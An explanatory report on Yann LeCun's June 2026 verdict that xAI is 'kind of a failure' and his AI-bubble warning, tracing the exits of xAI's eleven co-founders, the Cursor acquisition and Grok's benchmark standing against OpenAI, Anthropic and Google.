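# Yann LeCun's June 2026 verdict on xAI and his warning of an AI bubble

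## What LeCun said in June 2026, and about whom

Yann LeCun is a French-born computer scientist whose research helped lead to modern artificial intelligence. On Thursday 18 June 2026, the business broadcaster CNBC published an interview with him, and two of his remarks drew wide coverage. He called xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "kind of a failure". He also said that AI companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) would have to raise prices or cut costs, or there would be a "big bubble explosion". In a bubble, asset prices rest on expectations that the assets' future earnings cannot meet.

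LeCun was in Paris for VivaTech, an annual technology conference, where he also spoke on stage. Nolan (2026), in *Europe’s AI wake-up call*, listed growing demand for returns on AI spending among the event's dominant themes.

Six days before the interview appeared, SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that now owns xAI, began trading on the Nasdaq. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, more than double what the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $160.95, up 19%. Michigan Public (2026) reported that this price valued SpaceX at more than $2 trillion and made Musk the world's first trillionaire. So LeCun was applying the word "failure" to part of a company whose shares investors had just bought in a record offering. He and the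 investors could both be right, because SpaceX's share price also reflects its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

### LeCun, Musk and xAI

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and journalists often call the three "godfathers of AI". Techzine attributed LeCun's title to his work on convolutional neural networks, AI models that learn to pick out patterns in data such as images. He was later chief AI scientist at Meta and then founded AMI Labs.

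AMI Labs competes with the companies LeCun criticised, but it uses a different technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all sell large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. AMI Labs works on world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun told the journalist Steven Levy at VivaTech that language models are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but that they offer no path to human-level intelligence. His bubble warning doesn't depend on their failing to reach human-level intelligence, because a very capable product can still sell for less than it costs to run.

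Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, launched xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders. He had been warning about AI for years. According to Fortune (2023), he had rated it a greater danger than a North Korean hydrogen bomb test and had called for a pause in its development. xAI set out to become a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the best level of ability at the time, and named its models Grok.

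In February 2026 Musk merged xAI with SpaceX in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. He said the purpose was to build data centres in orbit, which he considers the most cost-effective way to produce computing power for AI, Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX has since reported xAI's results as part of its AI segment. The Information's *SpaceXAI Exodus, OpenAI’s Apple Partnership Sours* (2026) called the unit "SpaceXAI" in May, but LeCun still called it xAI.

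SpaceX as a whole was losing money when it listed, with a net loss of $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Musk is its chairman and chief executive and holds roughly 85% of the votes, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (2026). His share of the votes matters because LeCun's complaint about xAI is largely about how Musk treats the people who work for him, and the other shareholders cannot replace Musk even if they all vote together.

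### The verdict on xAI

LeCun said of xAI, "The founding team has left, or was fired," conceding some uncertainty, as quoted in The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure*. Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’* noted that every co-founder except Musk had gone by June. LeCun said Musk now found it "very, very difficult" to hire top people in AI because he had "not behaved in sort of very good ways" toward the previous team. Asked whether he thought xAI could compete at the frontier, LeCun answered, "No, I don't," according to eWeek's *LeCun Calls Musk’s xAI a ‘Failure’, Warns of AI Bubble Burst* (2026).

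LeCun's last point was about compute, meaning the chips, power and data centres that AI companies use to build and run their models. xAI has two large data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and rents part of them to two rivals, Google and Anthropic. LeCun said Musk does this "because that's the only way he can recoup the cost".

LeCun's argument is that xAI's founders left after Musk treated them badly, and other researchers know it. The best researchers now stay away, so xAI cannot build models as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its data centres cost too much for its own products to pay for, so it has to recover the money by renting them out. LeCun did not spell out all of this. In particular, he went straight from xAI's poor outlook to the rented data centres. The missing step is presumably that weaker models attract fewer paying users.

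LeCun's verdict rests mainly on hiring. Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He and LeCun therefore agree that the first version of the company fell short, but they disagree about whether Musk can staff the second. A company can survive losing its founding team if equally good people will take the jobs, and LeCun claims they won't.

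LeCun's phrase "left, or was fired" leaves open why the founders went. A researcher with an offer from xAI has an obvious reason to hesitate if Musk pushed them out, but can infer much less about Musk if they left for better offers or to start their own companies. Techzine wrote that LeCun blamed Musk's behaviour for the departures, which goes a little beyond his quoted words. In the quotation, he cites that behaviour only to explain why new people are hard to hire.

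In his stage talk with Levy, LeCun complained that every lab poaches the same engineers and chases the same benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). This gives some support to the hiring argument. If the labs do recruit from one small pool, people in it will tend to know one another, and a bad reputation with former colleagues should hurt an employer more than it would in a larger field.

The remark about rent is easier to dispute. The AI segment did have an operating loss (running costs in excess of revenue, before interest and tax) of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But a company may rent out its data centres because it has no better use for them or because tenants are offering a very good price, and the contracts look the same to an outsider in both cases. TechSpot took the deals with Google and Anthropic as a sign of how expensive compute has become and how many companies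 want it. LeCun ruled out that explanation by saying "only way", and he cited no figures to support his claim.

He was kinder about Musk's other businesses. In 金融界's Chinese-language account, *“AI教父”杨立昆锐评马斯克* (2026), he says that SpaceX is doing very well. He adds that he owns a Tesla and finds its driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, useful even though the car does not truly drive itself. Most English-language coverage dropped this part, which complicates his case because Musk runs all three companies. In the remarks that reporters published, LeCun did not explain why Musk's way of treating staff would keep good people out of xAI but not good engineers out of SpaceX. One possible reason is that a leading AI researcher can choose among several rich employers, while a rocket engineer probably has fewer.

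### The warning about a bubble

The second argument covers the whole industry. An AI company pays for computation at two stages. Training produces a model, and the company pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference runs the finished model for users, and the company pays for it every time someone asks a question. Companies usually measure this use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and usually bill business customers by the token.

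LeCun's reasoning, as eWeek and The Next Web quoted it, has six steps:

1. The prices of AI services are going up.
2. The cost of running them is going down, "but not nearly fast enough".
3. All of the companies are therefore losing money.
4. For most people, investors are paying for the use.
5. That cannot go on for very long.
6. So the labs will have to raise prices or cut costs, or the bubble will burst.

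In steps 1 and 2, rising prices and falling running costs narrow the gap between what a service costs the labs and what it earns them. LeCun's complaint is that the gap is narrowing too slowly. The Next Web missed this when it summarised him as saying that AI services are getting more expensive to run than the labs can charge for.

A narrowing gap between price and cost can still be a problem. Suppose a lab charges each user $6 a month for a service that costs $10 to run, and investors cover the other $4. A year later, the price is $7, the cost is $9 and the gap has halved to $2. If the number of users has doubled, investors still cover the same total.

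In step 3, LeCun spoke of the cost of running the services, which is inference. A lab can make a profit on every answer it sells and still lose money over the year, because it also pays to train its next model. Large losses therefore don't show that a lab sells its service below cost. A lab that loses money on each answer has to change its prices or its running costs, because growth would only increase its losses. A lab that loses money because of training could in principle train less, at the risk of falling behind its rivals, or grow until its sales cover the training bill.

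Step 4 includes the qualifier "for most people", which may refer mainly to individuals who use a chatbot for free or for a flat monthly fee. Businesses that pay by the token could be covering the cost of serving them, and LeCun said nothing that rules this out.

Gizmodo pointed to the ride-hailing company Uber as an awkward precedent for step 5. Uber spent investors' money for years to keep its fares below its competitors', then raised them once those competitors had gone. Interest rates were close to zero for much of that period, which made investors patient. Rates are higher now, but Gizmodo observed that AI companies have still been able to raise nearly endless sums. Subsidised prices can evidently last a good while, so "very long" doesn't set a precise limit.

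Several outlets paired LeCun's warning with a recent remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called AI costs a "huge issue". Altman was talking about what businesses pay for AI, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* made clear, and those payments are income for the labs. His remark bears on how customers might react to a price rise, but it is poor evidence that the labs are selling at a loss, though The Next Web took it as a sign that LeCun's worry was widespread.

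The sixth step made headlines, but it is a weaker prediction than the headlines suggest. LeCun did not say when the crash would come, how large it would be or which company would fall first, and his published remarks include no figures for prices, running costs or losses. He also allowed that the labs might avoid a crash by raising their prices or cutting their costs, so either outcome would fit his prediction. Events would clearly count against him only if the labs turned out not to be losing money, or if they went on losing it at the same rate for years while investors kept funding them.

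The warning also bears on his verdict on xAI. Anthropic is one of the tenants in Memphis, and according to LeCun, investors partly subsidize its customers. If he is right, some of the rent that lets Musk recoup his costs comes from those investors and would be at risk in the crash LeCun described.

### Two easy misreadings

The Next Web and The Decoder both date AMI Labs' funding round to March, three months before LeCun's interview. He was therefore not running down his competitors to close that round, though he still had an interest in the subject as the founder of a rival company. The Next Web's introduction could leave readers thinking he was fundraising at the time, because it mentions his "$1bn startup" right after the warning without saying there when the money came in.

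The other misreading is about how the labs could avoid a crash. LeCun named both price rises and cost cuts, but The Next Web's introduction had the labs facing a crash "unless they raise prices", and *Yann LeCun Calls Elon Musk’s xAI ‘Kind Of A Failure’* (Paul, 2026) also left cost cuts out of its summary. Without the cost cuts, his warning becomes a claim that the industry will collapse unless customers pay more, and the outcome depends entirely on how much they will accept. In LeCun's version, a lab that made its models cheap enough to run could keep its prices the same.

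## How xAI's eleven other founders left

Musk started xAI in March 2023 with eleven other people, most of them AI researchers from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three years later all eleven had reportedly gone. (The figure of twelve co-founders in some reports includes Musk.) LeCun's phrase "left, or was fired" covers all of them, but for most, press reports give some idea of which happened.

A few months after xAI launched, Beltran's *xAI org chart* (2023) listed ten of the eleven with their earlier employers, leaving out only Jimmy Ba. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) names all eleven. The table below also draws on Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) for the earlier exits and on Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* for the later ones. A dash means these outlets gave no reason or no next job.

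| Founder | Came from | Work at xAI | Left | Reason given or reported | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure | April 2024 | – | OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | AI research | February 2025 | – | – |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | Chief engineer | August 2025 | To start a venture capital firm | His own firm |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | Mathematician | January 2026 | Health | – |
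| Tony Wu | Google | Led the reasoning team | 9–10 February 2026 | "Time for my next chapter" | – |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Wanted to rethink "the big picture"; reported tension over model performance | – |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Led the computer-use team, then Macrohard | 26 February 2026 | – | – |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Grok's coding product | Week of 9 March 2026 | Reportedly pushed out | – |
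| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Led image generation and coding | 12 March 2026 | Reportedly lost his main duties | – |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | Led pretraining; also worked on coding | Late March 2026 | – | – |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Musk's deputy | 27 March 2026 | Reportedly lost access to company systems | – |

### From single exits to a rush

Until the end of 2025, xAI's founders left one at a time, months apart. Kosic went first, and his exit stayed out of the news for two months. *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) dated it to April 2024 from his LinkedIn profile, and OpenAI confirmed that he had returned there. A month after he left, xAI announced a $6 billion funding round. The slides it had sent to prospective investors featured him prominently as a founding member. Szegedy left ten months after Kosic, and Babuschkin six months after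 that. Senior managers also left, and Nolan listed the general counsel, the chief financial officer and the head of product engineering among the departures in the year to February 2026.

Yang stepped back in January 2026, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February. Wu resigned about a week later, and Ba followed within a day. Pohlen left on 26 February, according to AI Directory's *Most xAI original co-founders have left since 2023*. Dai and Zhang left in the same week of March, after which only Kroiss and Nordeen remained. Business Insider reported on Wednesday 25 March that Kroiss was telling people he would leave, according to VibeHub's *Elon Musk’s last co-founder reportedly leaves xAI*. Nordeen had left by that Friday.

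xAI took almost three years to lose its first four founders and less than seven weeks to lose the other seven. The merger may have prompted the later departures, which began soon after it, but Musk was also unhappy with several of xAI's products and was reorganising the teams that made them.

### Trouble over coding and Macrohard

Musk's main complaint was about coding. By early 2026 xAI was competing for programmers with two established products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Next Web reported that Musk publicly admitted in mid-March that xAI's coding tools were no match for either. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to use Grok for technical work because rival tools were better, and that some xAI employees were writing code with Claude.

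The complaint therefore had some substance, and many employers would replace the managers of a product that had fallen this far behind. Babu (2026), summarising the Financial Times's account in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports*, wrote that Musk sent "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI, and that they dismissed several employees whose work they found inadequate. Staff complained that the turmoil was hurting morale and holding the company back. Business Insider reported that xAI had cut dozens of people since February from the Macrohard team and the team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

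Macrohard, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, was xAI's biggest bet. Musk announced it in August 2025. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the goal as an agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself) that could do anything a white-collar worker can do. On 11 February, the day after Ba left, Musk told staff that xAI would now have four divisions. They were Macrohard, coding, Imagine, and Grok's chatbot and voice product, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

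Within about a month of the reorganisation, three of the four divisions had lost a founder who had led their work. Futurism's *Back to One* noted that Pohlen left 16 days after taking charge of Macrohard. Zhang, who had led both Imagine and the coding work, had left by 12 March. By the middle of March, xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard. Musk then moved Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, over to restart it, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*. Macrohard became a joint project with Tesla.

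Quiroz-Gutierrez blamed the stall on the loss of talent. LeCun's argument holds only if people left before the products suffered. But Business Insider's sources said that Musk had been frustrated with the progress of Macrohard and Imagine, the teams where xAI made its cuts. The coding product is a clearer case because it was already behind its rivals while Zhang and Dai, who worked on it, were still at the company. Musk reportedly blamed Zhang for its problems. The founders' departures may have made xAI's position worse, but they can't be the original cause of its weakness in coding.

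The Financial Times reported that researchers were also leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burnt them out, or because rivals had offered them more. The Next Web cited reports that Meta had offered up to $300 million over four years to keep top AI researchers. eWeek also cited a rule that staff work from the office, and accusations that Musk had asked engineers to manipulate results to fit his political positions.

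These conditions also make it hard to distinguish resignations from firings. Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk concentrates on a problem, he usually either fires people or makes them so miserable that they quit. The founders were not the only people who left. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt counted more than 50 Grok researchers and engineers who had left since the merger through layoffs, firings and resignations.

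### What the merger did to the founders' shares

SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in its own stock, so xAI's shareholders received SpaceX shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion. Investors had valued it at $24 billion in May 2024, although a good part of the increase came from new investment and from xAI's 2025 merger with the social network X.

Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, told Business Insider that founders who leave before a listing either are cashing out or have lost faith in the management. Cashing out doesn't fit very well, because SpaceX only listed in June and quitting in February or March did not turn anyone's shares into money. But the merger may have removed a reason to stay. xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's valuation, so a founder's shares now depended far more on rockets and satellites than on the next version of Grok. A founder who had already earned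 those shares could leave xAI without putting much of their value at risk.

Paul Nary, who studies mergers at the University of Pennsylvania, told Business Insider that companies heading for a listing usually take steps to keep their best people until the listing is over. Coverage of the exits did not reveal whether xAI tried to do this or how many shares each founder would have lost by leaving early, so the influence of money on any one of the eleven is a guess.

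### Musk's explanation

Musk gave two explanations, about a month apart, that are hard to reconcile. In February he played down the exits as part of a planned reorganisation. According to a New York Times report that Quiroz-Gutierrez cited, he told an all-hands meeting that some people suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. He also told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" and that whoever moved faster would lead.

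Musk was much harsher on Thursday 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure. He admitted in a post that xAI had not been built right and needed rebuilding, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. The next day he apologised to the "many talented people" whom xAI had refused a job or even an interview over the years, and promised to get back in touch with the promising ones.

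According to Musk's February account, the founders had done their job and the company had outgrown them. In March he said the job had been done badly, but not by whom. He had recruited the founders himself and was chief executive while they built the company, so the criticism falls on him as well. The admission was also awkward because Tesla had put $2 billion into xAI in January, and Tesla shareholders were suing Musk for steering their money into his private venture. The Next Web thought it strengthened their case. Musk had little to gain then by exaggerating xAI's faults, which makes his March account more believable.

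Musk said Tesla had gone through something similar. According to Business Insider, he ousted Martin Eberhard, a co-founder and former chief executive, in 2008, and another co-founder, Marc Tarpenning, left soon after. Tesla went through two more chief executives before Musk took the job himself and built the company into the world's most valuable carmaker. Business Insider also said the retooling Musk had in mind happened "nearly a decade ago", which doesn't match 2008, so he may have been thinking of a later episode.

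Either way, Musk can point to Tesla, which lost founders under him and then did extremely well. But as Business Insider observed, Tesla had few rivals in electric cars, while xAI is chasing OpenAI and Anthropic in a crowded market. Elson objected that a company like xAI consists mainly of what its people know, and that equipment and patents matter much less. That is a little too strong, since xAI's data centres are good enough for rivals to rent, but it does apply to Musk's goal of building better models, which he has to do without the people who designed the first ones.

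The Next Web cited a more recent precedent, Twitter, which lost most of its senior leaders and roughly 80% of its workforce within months of Musk's purchase in 2022. Twitter survived as X, but keeping a working service online with a depleted staff is easier than catching up with the best AI labs.

### Who left and who was fired

Gizmodo noted that the founders said little in public when they left. Much of what is known about the March exits comes from unnamed insiders. Business Insider wrote that Musk "appeared to suggest" in a post on X that he had fired the co-founders, but did not quote the post. This is too little evidence to establish how all eleven left.

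Zhang's departure is the best-documented case of Musk pushing out a founder. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that Musk had blamed Zhang for the coding product's problems and taken away his main duties, and that Zhang had told colleagues he was leaving as a result. Zhang confirmed his departure on X. He may have formally resigned, but by their account he had already lost most of his job. Babu's summary describes Musk pushing out "more co-founders" and names only Zhang and Dai, so the plural presumably includes Dai, but it gives no details of what happened to him.

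Nordeen's exit looks more like an outright dismissal, and it was the most surprising. A former colleague told Business Insider, "I thought he'd go down with the ship." Nordeen was a manager who had worked on Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance team, a long-time friend of Musk's cousin James, and one of the aides who helped Musk take over Twitter. At xAI he reported directly to Musk, according to *The last co-founder of xAI has also left* (Hüseynzadə, 2026).

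In the last week of March, Nordeen suddenly lost access to the company's systems and disappeared from a group chat that included Musk and hundreds of engineers. He made no announcement, but later posted a photograph of a hiking trail captioned "Touching some grass", internet slang for getting away from the screen.

Gizmodo took this to mean that Musk had reportedly forced Nordeen out. Business Insider described the lost access but stopped short of saying that Musk forced him out. Companies routinely close the accounts of people who resign, so the closed account proves little by itself, and the suddenness is better evidence. Nordeen was not a leading researcher, but his exit may still have hurt recruitment, because newcomers have little reason to feel secure if a friend of the family can lose his job overnight.

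Wu's and Ba's departures are harder to classify. In a post quoted by the Memphis Flyer, Wu wrote, "I resigned from xAI today," and added that he would deeply miss the people. Ba thanked Musk and said he would stay close as a friend of the team. He wrote that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026). This is a machine-learning joke. Training programs use the gradient to work out how to adjust a model, and Ba is known for co-writing the 2014 paper on Adam, a very widely used method for making those adjustments.

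Both farewells were friendly, but Business Insider reported that xAI had narrowed both men's roles. Reuters' *xAI Co-Founders Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba Join Exodus* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Ba resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve the models. These accounts can all be true, since people do resign when their roles shrink, and anyone who still holds shares in a company about to list has a good reason to be polite about leaving.

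Nothing suggests that Musk fired Kosic, Babuschkin or Yang. Kosic went back to a rival, and Babuschkin started his own firm. Yang stepped back after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, NBC News reported in *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI*. All three left before the merger, so their exits are little evidence of how Musk treated people during the rebuilding.

On this evidence, Musk probably pushed out two founders, Zhang and Nordeen, and perhaps Dai as well. Wu and Ba resigned after losing part of their responsibilities. So LeCun's "or was fired" has a real basis, but in fewer than half of the cases. The Next Web erred in the other direction by concluding that all eleven chose to leave, since Zhang and Nordeen seem to have had little choice.

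It is not known why Szegedy, Pohlen and Kroiss left. Szegedy left a year before the merger, so the reorganisation can't explain his exit. Pohlen had run Macrohard for little more than two weeks, so exhaustion or a disagreement seems likelier than a dismissal for poor results, but that is speculation. Kroiss may have been the most damaging loss of the three, because he led pretraining, the long first stage of training that every later improvement to a model builds on. He told people in March that he was leaving, but his reasons did not reach the press.

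## Whether xAI can still hire and compete at the frontier

Kroiss ran pretraining, a job that shows what a lab can lose when a senior researcher leaves. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a lab can't repeat it many times to find the best settings. The people in charge decide beforehand which data to use, how quickly to let the model change, and what to do if it suddenly gets worse. They base these decisions on what went wrong in earlier runs. Much of this knowledge is never written down, especially the ideas they tried and dropped. Their successors can rediscover it, but that may take several failed runs.

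One departure can also lead to others. Researchers often join a lab to work with a particular person, and when that person moves to a rival or starts a company, they contact their old colleagues first. Those who stay have more work and fewer people to learn from. Outsiders also notice the departures, which is the step LeCun stressed. A depleted lab may also correct its mistakes more slowly, because a newcomer may need a week to discover that faulty data is spoiling a run, when an experienced researcher can sometimes tell within an hour.

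The evidence for these steps at xAI is strongest for the follow-on departures, which Wayt counted, though not all of those people chose to leave. There is much less evidence about xAI's reputation among recruits, because people who turn down a job seldom announce it. Musk's promise in March to get back in touch with candidates xAI had rejected suggests that he was short of people, but also that plenty had once wanted to work there.

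Lost knowledge and slow correction should make xAI's models worse. Grok improved much faster in the summer of 2026 than LeCun's argument would suggest, but it fell behind again in the autumn.

### Founders at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI shows that a lab can lose most of its founders and still compete at the frontier. It named eleven founders, including Musk, in December 2015. By the end of 2024, only Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba still worked there. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one point behind the top-ranked model on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which combines the results of several benchmarks into one score.

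OpenAI's founders, however, left over about nine years, during which the company hired and trained many other researchers, while xAI lost most of its founders within weeks. A closer parallel is the group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. Most of them were not OpenAI founders, but they included its head of research, Dario Amodei, and Tom Brown, first author on the paper about GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI recovered well enough to launch ChatGPT about two years later, but the people it lost built its strongest competitor.

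Anthropic still had all its founders at the end of 2025, and its models have led the Artificial Analysis rankings for much of 2026. That fits LeCun's argument, but founders are also more likely to stay at a company that is doing well, so Anthropic's success may explain why they stayed. Three companies are too few to show much more than that a lab can survive losing its founders if it has good successors in place. We can't tell whether xAI had such successors from the number of founders who left.

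### The purchase of Cursor

Musk filled some of the gaps with people from his other companies, such as Elluswamy from Tesla, but his biggest move was SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents. SpaceX announced the deal within days of its stock market listing and closed it on 14 August. It paid in shares, valuing Cursor at $60 billion, according to a stock exchange filing cited in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026).

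The two companies were working together before then. Grok 4.5, which xAI launched on 8 July, was the first model it had trained with Cursor, as Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported. (xAI officially took the name SpaceXAI that week, and by December it was using SpaceXSI.)

With Cursor, Musk got a team that had already built a coding product professional programmers would pay for, something xAI had been trying and failing to do. On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", the name of xAI's existing coding tool. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, noted that the renamed editor keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work from step to step. The harness now also runs xAI's older tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). So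 when the products merged, xAI adopted Cursor's engineering for a central part of both.

The deal probably brought useful data too. The maker of a coding tool can learn which suggestions programmers keep or delete, at least from customers who allow it, and a lab can train its next model on that data. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists "high-quality engineering data" among the ingredients of the company's August model. The company doesn't say where the data came from, but Cursor is a likely source.

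Cursor also brought in $608 million of revenue between 14 August and the end of September, a pace of about $4.6 billion a year. This is poor evidence of demand for Grok, because Cursor lets its customers choose models from other companies, including Anthropic and Google. The revenue also depends on those companies continuing to give Cursor access to their models. OpenAI said it would cut off Cursor's access on 12 November, then extended it without giving a new end date.

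The purchase is also weak evidence about hiring. Cursor's employees came with the company rather than each choosing an offer from Musk over one from OpenAI, which LeCun says top researchers won't do. The number who remain in a year or two would be better evidence, because people who stayed for the money will have less reason to stay by then.

Hiring might come to matter less. SpaceX said a small team of engineers, product managers and designers used Grok Build's own agents to rewrite part of the product in weeks, a job it had expected to take months. If that is typical, a lab can replace some of its missing engineers with software. But the founders who left mostly did research, and rewriting an existing product faster is very different from deciding how to train the next model.

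### Reid Hoffman's "train wreck"

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, took the purchase as a sign of weakness. In a podcast interview that Fortune covered six days after LeCun's, he said that SpaceX "isn't an AI company" and was using its share price to buy its "way into relevance". He called xAI "a complete train wreck" at building models and said it was on its "third restart" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*).

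Hoffman has more direct interests in the matter than LeCun does. He has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he will remain on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner, until the end of 2026. He also attributed the "train wreck" description to Musk, but Musk's reported admission in March was milder.

He was also sceptical of Cursor, saying it seemed "to be fading over the horizon" now that programmers had Claude Code and Codex. The revenue figures don't show a collapse, but without comparable figures for earlier months they can't rule out a slowdown. His point about buying relevance holds up better. Seven weeks after Fortune published his remarks, xAI had a model that matched OpenAI's best, but it had built it with help from the company it was buying.

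### Grok's scores against its rivals

In July 2025 nine of Musk's eleven co-founders still worked at xAI, and one of them, Jimmy Ba, joined him on stage to present Grok 4. Musk called it "the smartest AI in the world" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Grok 4's score of 73 on the Intelligence Index, three points above the best models from OpenAI and Google, gave his claim some support.

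xAI then fell a long way back. On the version of the index in use in August 2026, the older Grok 4.3 scored only 38, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, scored 62. When LeCun said that month that xAI could not compete at the frontier, he was describing a real gap.

The gap closed quickly. Grok 4.5 came out less than three weeks after the LeCun interview and scored 56. For a short time it was the "top non-Anthropic model", according to Artificial Analysis, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August with 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) ranked xAI alongside OpenAI and behind only Anthropic.

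The table compares Grok with each rival's best-scoring model at three points.

| Date | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4: 73 | Claude 4 Opus: 64 | o3: 70 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 70 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | Below 61 |
| October 2026 | Grok 4.7: 50 or lower | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Gemini 4 Argon: 50 |

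Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder. In September 2026, for instance, it dropped a science test that models had mastered and added long office projects (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In late October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Grok 4.7 was at least eight points behind the leader.

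Grok 4.6 arrived about two months after Claude Fable 5 and scored one point less, so in August xAI was roughly two months behind Anthropic. xAI was closer to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol was not yet ahead of Grok 4.5 in early July but appeared near the top of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* later that month, so Grok 4.6 was three to five weeks behind it.

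Musk's own estimate is the best guide to where Grok stood in September. A week before Grok 4.7 came out, he wrote that it was roughly equal to Claude Opus 5.0 but not to Opus 5.1, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Opus 5 was leading the rankings by late July, so by his estimate Grok was still about two months behind when Grok 4.7 launched on 21 September. xAI has released no new flagship model since, so if his estimate is right, the lag had grown to more than four months by early December.

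### Where Grok is strong and where it trails

Grok 4.6's performance varied a lot by task, which one overall score doesn't show. It did best as an agent, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported that it shared first place with Anthropic's Opus 5 on a separate index of such work, with 59 points each. Grok also cost less, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5. On long office projects, Grok needed about half as many steps as Opus 5 and a quarter of the input tokens, although Opus 5 did the work better.

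Grok 4.6 compared less well with its rivals on harder tests. On one version of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well an agent uses a computer's command line, it solved 88% of the tasks, level with the leading models. On a more difficult version, xAI reported a score of 26% for Grok, against about 34% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. A test on which most good models score highly can't show much difference between them, so Grok may have appeared level with them in August partly because the questions were easy.

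The pattern was similar a month later. In SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the new model scored 38% on the latest Terminal-Bench, compared with 58% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Grok beat Fable in legal work and electrical engineering and cost far less, since Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for the same quantities of tokens.

xAI chose the results in this table, and two of its choices weaken the comparison. The OpenAI column shows GPT-5.6 Sol, although xAI had tested the newer GPT-6 Astra and included it in a chart on the same page. The first coding test is CursorBench, which SpaceX owned by then. xAI still published its loss to Fable 5.1 on that test, by 51.8% to 46.3%.

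### Whether the lost founders explain the gap

The loss of founders, LeCun's explanation for xAI's weak models, doesn't fit the timing very well as the main cause. xAI still had nine of Musk's eleven co-founders when it led the index in July 2025. It was already behind in coding by early 2026, when most of them were still there, and it caught up with OpenAI that August, after all of them had left.

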